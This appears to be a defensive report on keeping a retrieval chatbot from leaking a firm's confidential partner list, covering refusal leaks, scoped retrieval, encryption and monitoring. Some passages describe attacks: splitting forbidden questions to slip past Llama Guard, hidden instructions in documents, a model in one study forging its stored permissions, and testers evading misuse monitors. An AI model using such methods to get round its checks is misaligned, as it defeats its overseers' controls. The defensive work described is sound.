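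We can calculate how much a refusal reveals. Let p be the chance, before the question, that a company is a partner. Let r₁ be the chance that the chatbot refuses to answer if the company is a partner, and r₀ the chance that it refuses if the company is not. After a refusal, the chance that the company is a partner is

$$P(\text{partner}\mid\text{refusal})=\frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0}$$

In the directory, 400 of the 2,000 companies are partners, so p is 20%. The table assumes that the chatbot always refuses to discuss a partner.

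| Chance of refusal for a company that is not a partner | Chance that a refused company is a partner |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

A refusal reveals nothing only if the chatbot is equally likely to refuse questions about partners and questions about other companies. If it always refuses questions about partners but refuses only half of those about other companies, a direct answer still shows that a company is not a partner. The rival can also repeat its question in new chats. If the chatbot decides at random each time whether to refuse a question about a non-partner, three refusals in a row raise the chance that the company is a partner from 20% to 67%. A firm that uses some non-partners as decoys would have to choose them once and always refuse to discuss them.

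Giving one identical reply for every name is simpler. The chatbot could say that it does not discuss whether any particular company is a partner, and give the sales team's telephone number. It has to use the same words for current partners, former partners, other installers and companies that don't exist. A rule that recognises confirmation questions should send this reply before the search runs. If the system instead drafts an answer and then deletes it, a longer delay or a few words briefly appearing on the screen could reveal which names are on the list.

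The rule also has to cover less direct questions. A correction, such as the earlier one about Pennywell IT in York, confirms or rules out a name as a direct reply does. A refusal to disclose "Fossgate's partner discount" also confirms a name, because the wording implies that Fossgate has one. It would be safer for the chatbot to reply that it does not discuss any company's commercial terms.

A filter that stops the chatbot from confirming who is a partner also affects customers who have a good reason to ask. A shop owner may want to know whether the person who has arrived to replace her tills really works for an authorised partner. If the chatbot can't tell her, she has to phone the firm, and she may not bother. The firm could give each partner a code for every job and let the chatbot confirm a visit only when the customer enters the code, but the firm would then have another system to run.

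The identical reply also does not protect a name that the chatbot gives out elsewhere. If someone can get Fossgate's name by asking for an installer in York, refusing to confirm it afterwards achieves little. The reply is most useful for partners that the chatbot never recommends.

### Why checks on single answers set no overall limit

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, explain formally why a series of acceptable answers can still reveal something unacceptable. They distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary tries to make a model produce a forbidden output. For each question q there is a set of forbidden answers, T<sub>q</sub>, and the adversary's score for an answer a is

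$$s(q,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a\in T_q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model is secure if this score is zero for every possible question and answer. If the example firm forbids answers that reveal discounts, renewal dates or more than two partner names, and its filters enforce these rules perfectly, every referral scores zero. A rival could collect all 400 names from 200 referrals, and the chatbot would still be secure by this definition.

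An inferential adversary tries to learn something from the answers, whether or not any of them is forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues measure its success by the change in its beliefs. Let p₀ be the probability that it gives to the correct answer before it questions the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. They define the leakage as

$$L=p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, because both are ninefold. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to the second rise, which leaves the adversary nearly certain.

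Two small leaks can together identify the Ripon partner. Suppose 20 local companies could be the partner, so p₀ is 5%. In one chat, the chatbot mentions that the partner specialises in garden centres, which is true of four of the companies. In a separate chat, it mentions that the partner opened in 2019, which is also true of four. Only one company fits both descriptions.

| What the rival has learned | Companies that fit | Leakage (natural logarithm) |
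|---|---|---|
| It specialises in garden centres | 4 | 0.40 |
| It opened in 2019 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Both facts | 1 | 3.00 |

A filter that allowed each answer to leak up to 0.5 would pass each fact on its own. Together the facts leak 3.00, nearly four times the sum of the separate amounts. The firm therefore can't limit the total leak by adding up the limits for individual answers.

Glukhov and colleagues also tested the idea in practice. They chose questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, had flagged as unsafe. The same filter checked every question sent to a larger model and every answer it gave. A small attacking model broke each forbidden question into harmless-looking parts and combined the larger model's replies. They compared this method with PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewording its request.

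With Mistral 7B as the attacking model, splitting the biology questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR. The filter flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per attack, out of about six, compared with 1.15 for PAIR. On chemistry, the leakage was 0.48 for splitting and 0.32 for PAIR, a difference that was not statistically significant. With Llama 8B as the attacking model, splitting the questions did significantly better in both subjects.

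The experiment concerns general knowledge, not company records. In it, the attacking model uses harmless facts to work out an answer that the filter would have blocked, but the rival may not have to work anything out, because each referral gives it part of the list. That makes a partner list easier to collect than the answers in the experiment, at least when the chatbot makes referrals.

Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence called information censorship, which limits the expected leakage from all the exchanges together. One way to enforce the limit is to randomly return an empty reply to some questions, with a probability that depends on how much an answer could leak in the worst case. They prove that any defence with such a limit also makes the model less useful to honest users.

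The guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard for the example firm to meet. It covers an adversary who asks up to a fixed number of questions, so the firm would have to know which questions came from the same person. The firm would also have to specify what nobody may learn, which is difficult because it is happy for customers to learn any one or two names. Leakage also depends on what the adversary believed beforehand, so the firm would have to guess how many partners the rival had already met at trade fairs.

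A simplified example shows how much the limit could hurt customers. Suppose each referral names two partners, a rival can ask 200 questions without getting repeated names, and the firm wants the rival to get no more than 40 names on average. The chatbot would have to leave 90% of referral questions unanswered. Because it cannot distinguish the rival's questions from customers', nine out of ten shop owners would also get no referral. If the firm could limit the rival to 30 questions, the chatbot would have to leave only a third unanswered.

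## What restricting retrieval can and cannot stop

Scoped retrieval restricts the search to records that this user may see for this purpose. If Fossgate Stock's record never enters the prompt, the generator can't quote, paraphrase or confirm it, however the user words the question. Most filters, by contrast, try to keep the generator from disclosing records that the search has already given it.

Adding the user, u, to the earlier formula for top-k retrieval gives

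$$D_u=\{d\in D: P(u,d)=\text{permit}\},\qquad D_k(q,u)=\operatorname{arg\,top-}k_{\,d\in D_u}\ \operatorname{sim}(q,d)$$

P is the firm's access policy, which permits or denies each user access to each record, and D<sub>u</sub> is the set of records that user u may see. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) gives almost the same condition.

The formula gives a strong guarantee. If two versions of the knowledge base differ only in whether they include Fossgate's record, and the user isn't allowed to see that record, then D<sub>u</sub> is the same in both. The prompt is therefore the same, and so is the probability of every possible answer. No wording can make the chatbot reveal which version it has, even if the model is easy to manipulate. The guarantee doesn't cover what the model learned about Fossgate in training, or information about Fossgate in other documents the user is allowed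 to see.

Arceo and Narsing tested the principle on 300 documents split equally among three invented departments. They sent 300 questions from users in one department about another department's documents. Unrestricted search returned at least one forbidden passage for 98% to 100% of the questions, while restricted search returned none. They also tried 90 hostile instructions, such as orders to ignore earlier rules. Unrestricted systems leaked in 62% or 80% of the attempts, depending on where the controlling program ran, while restricted systems never leaked.

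### From sign-in to answer

Suppose the example firm lets each partner see its own record, and an engineer at Ravensgill Systems signs in to ask the chatbot when her company's contract ends. The firm's login service checks her password and issues a signed token, a short digital statement that she works for Ravensgill. The chatbot's server verifies the signature and finds that Ravensgill's staff may read the help articles and Ravensgill's own record. It sends these permissions to the database with her question, and the database ranks only the permitted texts. The generator receives Ravensgill's record and answers that the contract ends in March.

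If she then says that she also manages Fossgate's account, the generator may treat this as true, but the next search still uses the permissions from her token. The server has to determine the permissions itself, because a persuasive user could influence any that the model set. A shop owner who uses the public chat without signing in has no token, so the server gives her an anonymous visitor's permissions.

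The restriction also has to run on the firm's server. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks in their tests when a program on the user's side applied the restriction, but they note that an attacker could alter such a program to skip it.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, takes the same approach. It advises organisations to let a model access only what it needs and what the user is allowed to see, and to control closely which content they index. It also repeats a warning from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, that people can bypass restrictions written only into the prompt.

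Restricting retrieval needn't make a chatbot noticeably slower. Arceo and Narsing found that the checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. In a separate test with artificial vectors, restriction raised the share of relevant passages among the top five from 20% to 43%, because other departments' documents no longer took up some of those five places.

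### Filtering before and after the search

A system can apply permissions before it ranks the records, or it can rank everything and then delete what the user is not allowed to see. Suppose that 150 of the firm's partners have agreed to public referrals and 250 have not. A shop owner asks about Leeds, and only two of the five best matches among all 400 partners have agreed. The generator receives five permitted partners if the system filters first, some from a little further away, but only two if it filters afterwards.

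A rival can learn about the hidden records from the missing results. If the chatbot usually offers five partners but offers only two for Leeds, the rival can infer that three hidden partners match Leeds better than the next visible one. By comparing the counts for many towns, the rival could estimate where the hidden partners are concentrated without learning any names.

Late filtering also gives customers worse answers. If a customer is permitted to see 150 of 400 records, a search that fetches five will keep fewer than two on average. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) defines the inflation factor as the ratio of all records to permitted ones, rounded up. Here it is three, so the search would have to fetch about 15 records to leave five.

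The problem can become severe in a large shared collection. Arceo and Narsing tested late filtering while fetching five times as many passages as they needed. They measured recall, the share of the right passages that the search found:

| Passages in the collection | Recall among the top five |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

Late filtering lost no recall in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of stored memories for AI agents. The study's search fetched 20 items, and each test contained only eight irrelevant ones, so they could never fill all 20 places. The loss depends on how many forbidden records rank above the permitted ones.

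Late filtering also leaves less room for error, because the database has already released the forbidden text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 118 defences for RAG systems, cites an experiment in which searching first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. This text doesn't reach the model if the filter works, but there is no other safeguard if it fails. When *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated mistakes in such filters, two of 1,000 queries leaked, compared with none when the database enforced the rules itself. The simulation set the error rate, so the result doesn't show how common these mistakes are in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates late filtering as insufficient alone, but its worked example, an insurance claims system, keeps it as a second check after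 an earlier filter.

A permission filter that runs after the search can leak information through timing, even if it works perfectly. Suppose a partner's employee can search the firm's partner table directly, and the database hides other partners' rows. If the database finds matching rows before it checks permissions, a search that matches a hidden row takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing. Both searches return an empty result, but the employee can infer from the delay that a hidden row exists. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) used such delays to recover exact values, and then whole rows, from PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They also recovered fragments of hidden text from two text-search systems, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, using ranking scores that depend partly on hidden documents.

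These attacks need precise control over the database query. Someone typing sentences into a chat window has much less control, and the seconds the generator takes to write a reply would probably mask small differences in search time. The danger is greater if the firm also gives partners or staff a direct search tool for the same database.

Databases filter after searching mainly because it is faster. Espiritu and Cash explain that if PostgreSQL checks permissions first, it often can't use its index and has to read the whole table. Keeping a separate index for every group of users avoids this, but stores shared records several times. In an example from Han and colleagues, separate indexes for three roles require 1.5 times the storage. Their method copies only some shared records, and in tests with one role per query it ran 2.2 to 5.6 times faster than SIEVE, an earlier method that also keeps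 several indexes. They note that scanning every record is faster than using an index when the collection is small. The example firm has only 400 partner records, so it can check permissions first and compare every permitted record with the question.

Product descriptions don't always make clear whether a system filters during or after the search. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, as a product that can filter during the search. *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (2026) reports that pgvector filters afterwards. A firm can test its own system by adding several forbidden records that closely match a question and checking whether permitted results disappear.

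### When the chatbot searches with its own rights

A firm may have a correct access policy and still apply it to the wrong user. Chatbots usually connect to the database through their own account, which often has broad access because the same chatbot serves customers, partners and staff. If the search uses that account's rights, an anonymous visitor can reach everything the chatbot can.

This is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write usage statistics to a system folder, which also held the company's billing records. One user entered the billing file's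 name for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

The user had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy considered having the compiler refuse that file name but rejected this because the folder contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He instead proposed giving the compiler a separate capability for each file, a token that both identifies the file and grants access to it. The compiler would then write the notes using the token supplied by the user, who could not supply one for the billing file.

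A language model makes this problem harder because text in its prompt can change the requests it makes. David C suggests treating such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that he advises organisations to limit the damage a confused model can do, and to reconsider using a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk.

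Checking the user's rights may still leave too much within reach. Suppose that a regional manager at the example firm looks after 60 partners and asks an internal chatbot to summarise a letter from one of them. A hidden instruction in the letter tells the model to look up the other partners' discounts. The manager may see all 60 records, so every access check succeeds. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, express the exposure as

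$$\text{Reachable}(p)=\bigcup_{t\in E(p)}\text{Rows}(t)$$

E(p) is the set of companies whose data user p may see, and Rows(t) is the data about company t. One successful manipulation can reach the data about every company in E(p), even if the task concerns only one of them.

Baig and colleagues tested this in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In one set-up, the model's request named a company, and the service checked that the user was entitled to that company's data. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext, the model requested data outside the current task 26 times, and the service supplied it every time. The researchers then removed the company's name from the request and had the server set it from the user's verified credentials, so the model couldn't request another company's data. In 12 of 56 trials, however, the model got around this restriction by forging the stored permissions,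 which it could write to. The firm therefore has to sign the permissions and keep them where the model can't change them.

The design can be slow for users with access to many companies. In one version, a check against a list of permitted companies made a query take 57 times as long, because the database could no longer use its index. Rewriting the query fixed this where the relevant column had an index.

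### What encryption protects

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes a system that encrypts both the stored text and its vectors, because someone who steals the vectors can partly reconstruct the text. When a user signs in, the system decrypts her private records, adds the public ones, runs an ordinary top-k search and gives the results to the generator. Someone who fails to sign in can search only the public records.

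Their proof concerns an attacker who can read the stored files but not the keys, which special hardware protects while the system is running. If the attacker chooses two texts and receives one of them encrypted, she can't tell which one it is noticeably more often than by guessing. The encryption therefore protects the partner list if someone steals a backup or the hosting company is dishonest.

Zhou and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a long series of questions, and their design stops outsiders by denying them the private records. It doesn't limit how much of the partner list a signed-in user can collect by asking many questions about records she may read. A public referral chatbot has to use its partner records to answer anonymous visitors, so a rival gets the same decrypted text as a customer. Liu and colleagues point out that encrypting the vectors doesn't stop the model from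 quoting retrieved passages to a user.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several related designs, some of which search encrypted vectors without decrypting them, and notes that the designs commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. Liu and colleagues cite one design in which encryption cut a reconstruction score from 83 to 12, on a scale where 100 is a perfect copy.

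Differential privacy comes closer to the problem of repeated questions, because it limits how much any one record can affect the answers. In its simplest form, for any set of answers A and two knowledge bases D and D′ that differ in one record,

$$P(A\mid D)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A\mid D')$$

A smaller ε gives more privacy. Liu and colleagues describe Private-RAG, a system that answers hundreds of questions with ε at about 10. It gives each document a privacy budget and permanently stops retrieving the document once the budget runs out.

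A limit of this kind conflicts with referrals. Suppose that, without Fossgate's record, the chance that at least one of several hundred answers will name Fossgate is one in a million. With ε at 10, adding the record can multiply this chance by at most about 22,000, to 2.2%, so the chatbot would almost never refer a customer to Fossgate. The method suits questions that many records answer the same way, such as how long an installation usually takes.

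### What scoped retrieval misses

Scoped retrieval depends on correct labels. If 5% of the 400 partner records are wrongly labeled "public", the public chatbot can disclose 20 partners who never agreed to referrals. A welcome pack stored with the installation guides may also inherit their "public" label. Denying access to anything without an explicit permission helps with missing labels but not with wrong ones.

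Liu and colleagues cite a defence that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of its labels were wrong. They also describe ARBITER, which uses a model to judge what each role may see. Its F-score was 0.89, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter. Another filter found only 74% of what it should have when questions about confidential projects didn't name them. A firm should therefore be wary of asking a model to guess permissions that the firm could record itself.

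Permissions also change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a policy change can mean updating every passage that a document was split into. If Fossgate withdraws from public referrals, the firm has to relabel Fossgate's partner record and find every other passage about Fossgate.

Deleting a record may leave its vector behind. In an experiment described by Liu and colleagues, deleted vectors remained in the index, and until the owner rebuilt it, an attacker with access to the index could partly reconstruct the deleted text. If the example firm removes its partner list, it should also rebuild the index.

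Partner names can also appear in documents that customers are meant to read. The old support tickets may name partners, and a published case study may thank the company that installed the tills. A filter that permits or denies whole documents will let these names through. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes newer systems that check individual names and details before the text reaches the model, much as a name blocklist checks the finished answer. The firm can also delete partner names from support tickets before indexing them, since customers don't need the names to fix a scanner fault.

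Summaries can combine material with different permissions. Suppose that a program with access to every ticket writes a weekly summary for the help centre, and one sentence says that partners in Hull and York reported the same fault. Each original ticket may have the right label, but the summary is a new document. If A(d) is the set of people who may read document d, the safe audience for a summary of n documents is

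$$A(\text{summary})=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}A(d_i)$$

A summary should be open only to people who may read all of its sources. The firm can publish it more widely if someone removes the restricted details and checks the result.

A cache, which stores answers for reuse, can bypass the search. If an employee asks who covers York, the system may store the full answer and give it to a public visitor who later asks the same question. The cache has to keep answers separate for each set of permissions. Arceo and Narsing warn about cached tool results and about long conversations, where text retrieved earlier stays in the prompt unless the system checks permissions again at each turn.

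Shared memory carries the same risk. Some assistants save facts from one conversation to use in later ones, so a customer who mentions that Otterburn Tills serviced her shop may add a partner's name to the memory. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 prompts. The two designs that checked permissions before ranking put none into 200,000 prompts and found more of the permitted items than unrestricted search.

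In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that giving each user a separate memory stops users from extracting one another's data, but that a malicious external tool connected to the assistant could still collect a user's memories.

The most serious gap for the example firm is that restricting retrieval doesn't stop people who may see each record but not the whole list. The policy P(u,d) applies to one record at a time. If any customer may receive the name of any partner, it permits all 400 records, so D<sub>u</sub> contains the full list and the scoped search returns the same results as an ordinary one. Limiting each customer to nearby partners doesn't help much if she can claim to be anywhere.

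Of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, only 16 considered an authorised user as the threat, and only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the answers. A report that access control reduced leakage to zero therefore usually means that outsiders got nothing, and does not show how much a permitted user could collect.

### Three ways to refer customers

The simplest option for the example firm is to give the public chatbot no partner data. The firm removes the list from the chatbot's sources, along with any partner details in tickets and case studies, and has the chatbot send referral questions to the sales team. Nobody can then extract the list through the chatbot, but the chatbot can't make referrals either, so a shop owner whose tills fail on a Saturday may have to wait until Monday for one. A rival can still phone the sales team and pretend to be a customer,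 but has to persuade a person each time.

The second option is a locator, a small separate program that takes any postcode from the chatbot and returns only the nearest partner's name and telephone number. Discounts and renewal dates never reach the generator, so no question can extract them from this source. Customers get an immediate answer, and the firm can measure distances exactly instead of relying on similarity between texts.

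The locator still exposes nearly all the names. If partner i is at location x<sub>i</sub>, it appears for every postcode z in the set

$$V_i=\{z:\ \operatorname{dist}(z,x_i)\le \operatorname{dist}(z,x_j)\ \text{for every partner } j\}$$

A partner is at distance zero from its own postcode, so that postcode normally belongs to its set. The main exception is a tie. If Ravensgill and another partner share a business park and the locator always returns Ravensgill, the other partner stays hidden but also gets no referrals.

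Random postcodes would find rural partners quickly, because one partner may be the nearest for a large part of Wales. But a partner in central Manchester may be the nearest for only a few streets. If a random postcode has a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling in those streets, that partner will take about 5,000 lookups on average to appear. The rival could instead use the trade directory mentioned earlier, which lists 2,000 companies including all 400 partners, and enter each company's own postcode. This would reveal every partner, apart from those hidden by ties, in at most 2,000 lookups, unless the firm could cap that rival's lookups.

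The locator also reveals gaps faster than ordinary referrals do. If the nearest partner to Inverness is in Perth, a rival learns from one lookup that no partner is closer, and can discover that the firm is weak in Scotland without collecting most of the list.

The firm could reduce this exposure by dividing the country into 60 territories and always recommending the same partner in each. Lookups would then reveal at most 60 names, or 15% of the list. But the other 340 partners would get no referrals, and rotating the partners within each territory would gradually reveal the rest.

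The third option is to pass the customer's enquiry to a partner. The chatbot collects a description of the problem, a postcode and contact details. The server checks that the person is a customer, for instance by matching a licence number and calling the phone number on the account. A separate program chooses a partner and sends it the enquiry, and the partner contacts the customer. The generator never receives a partner's name, so the rival can't get one from the chatbot.

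The customer learns one name when the partner calls. A rival with three genuine customer accounts that made two enquiries through each would learn at most six names, or 1.5% of the list. It would also have to invent six problems that convince the engineers who call. The chatbot should give the same reply whether or not a partner works nearby, and the sales team should handle enquiries that no partner can take. Otherwise a reply that nobody covers Inverness would reveal the gap as clearly as the locator does.

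This design requires customers to agree to share their details and then wait. It also depends on partners calling back. Shop owners who are still deciding whether to buy the software have no licence number, so the sales team would need another way to check them.

| | No partner data | Nearest-partner locator | Enquiry passed to a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | The sales team's number | A name and number at once | A call from a partner later |
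| Names a rival can collect | None from this source | Nearly all 400 | One per enquiry accepted as real |
| Gaps in coverage | Hidden | Visible after a few lookups | Mostly hidden, if every enquiry gets the same reply |
| Discounts and renewal dates | Hidden | Hidden, if the program returns only contact details | Hidden |
| Main cost to the firm | Lost referrals and more work for sales staff | Exposure of the list | Checking customers and following up enquiries |

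Passing on enquiries is the best choice for partners that want customers but not publicity. The locator is more useful for the 150 that have agreed to public referrals, and its leakage matters less for them because they are willing to be named. The firm can use both, listing the 150 in the locator and passing other enquiries on to the remaining 250. A rival could then collect the 150 names, but could no longer infer from a distant result that the firm has no closer partner.

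## Limits and monitoring across many conversations

If a chatbot names partners to strangers, the firm can protect most of its list only by limiting how many answers one rival can collect. The simplest limit is a daily cap on questions. At the example firm, 239 questions would reveal 95% of the list by random draws. If the firm allows each account 20 questions a day, asking them all takes 12 days from one account, but a rival with 12 accounts can finish in a day.

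Extraction from a real system would probably take longer. The experiments suggested that retrieving 70% of the list would take 450 to 3,200 questions, or 23 to 160 days with one account but only two days to two weeks with twelve. Few partners are likely to leave in five months, so even a rival who took that long would end up with mostly current names.

A lifetime cap makes waiting useless, and the rival then has to open more accounts. If it needs Q questions, each account allows L, and a new account costs c, the total cost is about

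$$c\left\lceil \frac{Q}{L}\right\rceil$$

With a lifetime cap of 30 questions per account, a competitor needs eight accounts to ask all 239. If an account requires only an email address, creating eight takes a few minutes. If each requires a £300 software licence, the eight cost £2,400, which a competitor might well pay to learn the names of nearly all the firm's partners. Without accounts, the firm can count questions only by browser or internet address. A competitor can change either within minutes, while all the shops in a shopping centre may share one address and use up each other's questions.

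### Counting partners instead of questions

A shop owner who spends an afternoon setting up her tills might ask the chatbot 25 questions and learn no partner's name. A question cap would cut her off, but a rival's 20 questions could bring it up to 100 names. It would be better to count the different partners that the chatbot has disclosed to each customer, once the firm has checked that the customer holds a licence. If A is the set of partners already disclosed to a customer and X the set that the next answer would disclose, the firm allows the answer only if

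$$|A\cup X|\le b$$

where b is the customer's disclosure budget. With a budget of two partners, a rival needs at least 190 licences to collect 380 names, at a cost of £57,000. If it couldn't steer each account towards new partners and got two random names from each, it would need about 600.

Two existing designs keep a similar count for each record instead of each user. *PlanTwin* (2026), which limits what a cloud-based AI model learns about a user's local data, gives every field a weight and blocks any disclosure that would take the total weight of the fields disclosed about an object above a threshold. This practical rule has no formal guarantee, but it would stop someone from collecting the Ripon partner's specialism, opening year and street until only one company fits. A rival could still take just the name from each of 400 records.

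*Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) studies attacks that test whether a particular document is in a knowledge base. It suggests requiring a stronger login, or refusing requests for a while, when the same document is retrieved repeatedly within a short time, but describes this as an incomplete defence. An efficient rival collecting the partner list would produce the opposite pattern, retrieving each record only once.

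The firm also has to decide what uses up the budget. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) measures how many personal details a model reveals over ten-turn conversations, counting each detail once. It excludes details already in the model's input because it is about leaks from training data. The firm would need to count names in the input, since its partners' names are there whenever the search retrieves them. It should also count a name the user typed, whether the chatbot confirms or denies that the company is a partner.

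Some honest customers need more than two names. A chain with 40 shops may want an installer near each, so the budget could grow with the number of licensed sites. A salesperson could also approve exceptions. The firm could also let budgets renew slowly. If each licence allowed four new names a year, a rival with ten licences would need more than nine years to collect 380 names.

Anonymous visitors are harder to limit. If the firm set one monthly limit for all of them together, a rival could use it up on the first morning and leave nothing for real shop owners. It is therefore better for the chatbot to refer anonymous visitors only to the 150 partners that have agreed to public referrals.

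### Watching a customer's whole history

If the firm keeps a history for each account, it can also look for patterns across questions. The number of partners disclosed to a customer normally stops rising after a few questions. But a rival who gets five random names per answer, with no limit on the total, would have about 47 names after ten questions and 89 after twenty.

| Sign of extraction | What most customers do | Honest users who show the same sign | How a rival can avoid it |
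|---|---|---|---|
| The number of partners keeps growing | Stop after a few names | A chain that is opening shops | Use more accounts, or wait |
| Questions cover all regions and trades evenly | Ask about one or two towns | A head office with shops everywhere | Give each account one region |
| No purchase, and no call to a partner | Often call someone | A buyer comparing systems | Buy a licence and call a few partners |
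| Hardly any questions about the product | Mostly ask for support | A new customer who only needs an installer | Add ordinary support questions |

These signs should work against a hurried rival with one account. They fail if the rival splits the work among 80 accounts that each ask about one town and get five names, because every account then looks like a local customer. Yao and colleagues argue that the malicious pattern exists only in the whole sequence of questions. They recommend tracing how questions relate over time, but they have not tested whether this works. In the one direct test described earlier, a detector that looked for patterns across a sequence caught only 24% of IKEA's questions.

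Researchers have done more work on harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on 582 such tasks, each divided into three to thirteen requests within one conversation written by a language model. With false alarms limited to at most 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor given only the current message caught 78% of the harmful ones, and one also given the earlier messages caught 96%.

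The monitors were much worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues defined a period for each conversation, from the AI agent's first harmful step until it achieves the harmful goal. The first warning fell within this period in only 14% to 50% of the harmful conversations, depending on the monitor, and nearly all the mistimed warnings came too early. The example firm would have the same problem. A rival that has asked about three towns looks like a small chain, and once it has collected 300 names, a warning is too late because the firm can't take them back.

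Monitors would probably catch a smaller share of attempts to extract a partner list. Many of the split-up tasks include a visibly wrong step, such as writing an email to steal passwords, which is presumably why a monitor could catch most of them from single messages. A series of referral requests contains no such step. Pramod and colleagues also caution that their results don't show how monitors would perform against someone who tries to evade them.

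### Linking separate accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied the harder case, in which the parts of a task arrive through different accounts. Their attacking program split hacking exercises into ordinary engineering jobs and gave each job to a separate AI agent. A standard monitor scored one conversation at a time. The new monitor also turned each conversation into a vector and grouped it with similar conversations from other accounts. Once a group contained enough mildly suspicious material, a language model reviewed it.

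| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts helped in both cases, but both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic. Suppose the example firm's chatbot has 10,000 conversations with customers and 100 with a rival, the same proportion as in the lower half of the table. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse customers in 147 conversations.

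Brown and colleagues count an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. That is reasonable for a hacking task, where one missing step may ruin the result. It is less suitable for a partner list, because a rival who is refused one answer still keeps every name it already has.

Grouping also depends on each part of the attack looking slightly suspicious. The monitor would group the rival's questions about installers with hundreds of similar questions from customers, and nothing in the group would prompt a review. When six people spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same message under different user names. It might likewise catch a careless extraction program that repeated its sentence patterns from one account to the next. But the testers could delay a review by renaming files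 or changing their vocabulary, which scattered an attack over several groups. Brown and colleagues then changed the monitor to compare related groups.

The firm may find it easier to detect that someone is collecting the list than to find out who. For example, the chatbot might normally get three referral questions a month about the Highlands and suddenly get forty, from visitors who never call a partner. The firm could then send all referral questions from anonymous visitors to the sales team for a few weeks. The same mild response suits a suspicious account, because most flagged accounts will probably belong to customers.

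### What statistical databases taught

The problem of people combining permitted answers to work out confidential facts is much older than chatbots. Census offices, for example, want to publish averages and totals without revealing any one person's income. The example firm would face a similar problem if it let partners ask the chatbot how their discount compared with the average in their area. It might try to protect individual discounts by refusing to give an average for fewer than ten partners.

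Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that a minimum group size almost never works. Suppose that 12 partners work in West Yorkshire, and Ravensgill Systems is the only one that specialises in fashion. The average discount of all 12 is 20%, a total of 240 percentage points. The average of the 11 that don't specialise in fashion is 19%, a total of 209 points. Both groups meet the minimum size, but subtracting 209 from 240 gives Ravensgill's discount, 31%.

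This version relies on knowing something about Ravensgill that sets it apart from the rest of a larger group. The paper also describes a general tracker, which works for any group that the user can specify, however small. Let T be a large group, such as all partners in the north, and T̄ everyone else. If q stands for the total discount of a group, then for any group C,

$$q(C)=q(C\cup T)+q(C\cup \bar T)-q(T)-q(\bar T)$$

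The first two totals together include every partner once and the members of C a second time, so subtracting the last two leaves only the total for C. If the minimum group size is ten, the rule allows all four questions as long as T contains between 20 and 380 of the 400 partners. Denning, Denning and Schwartz found that almost all databases have a suitable group and that it is usually easy to find.

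A firm could instead use query auditing, in which a program compares each new question with all earlier answers and refuses it if the combination would reveal an individual value. The program would refuse to give the second average for West Yorkshire. But Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim explained in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005) that refusals can leak information, much as a refusal to confirm a name can.

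Suppose a user asks for the highest discount among Ravensgill, Otterburn Tills and Fossgate Stock, and learns that it is 31%. She then asks for the highest among Otterburn and Fossgate alone. If either of them has the 31% discount, the answer is 31% again and doesn't show which, so the auditing program allows it. If neither has it, the answer would be lower and would prove that Ravensgill does, so the program refuses. If she knows how the program works, she can conclude from the refusal that Ravensgill's discount is 31%.

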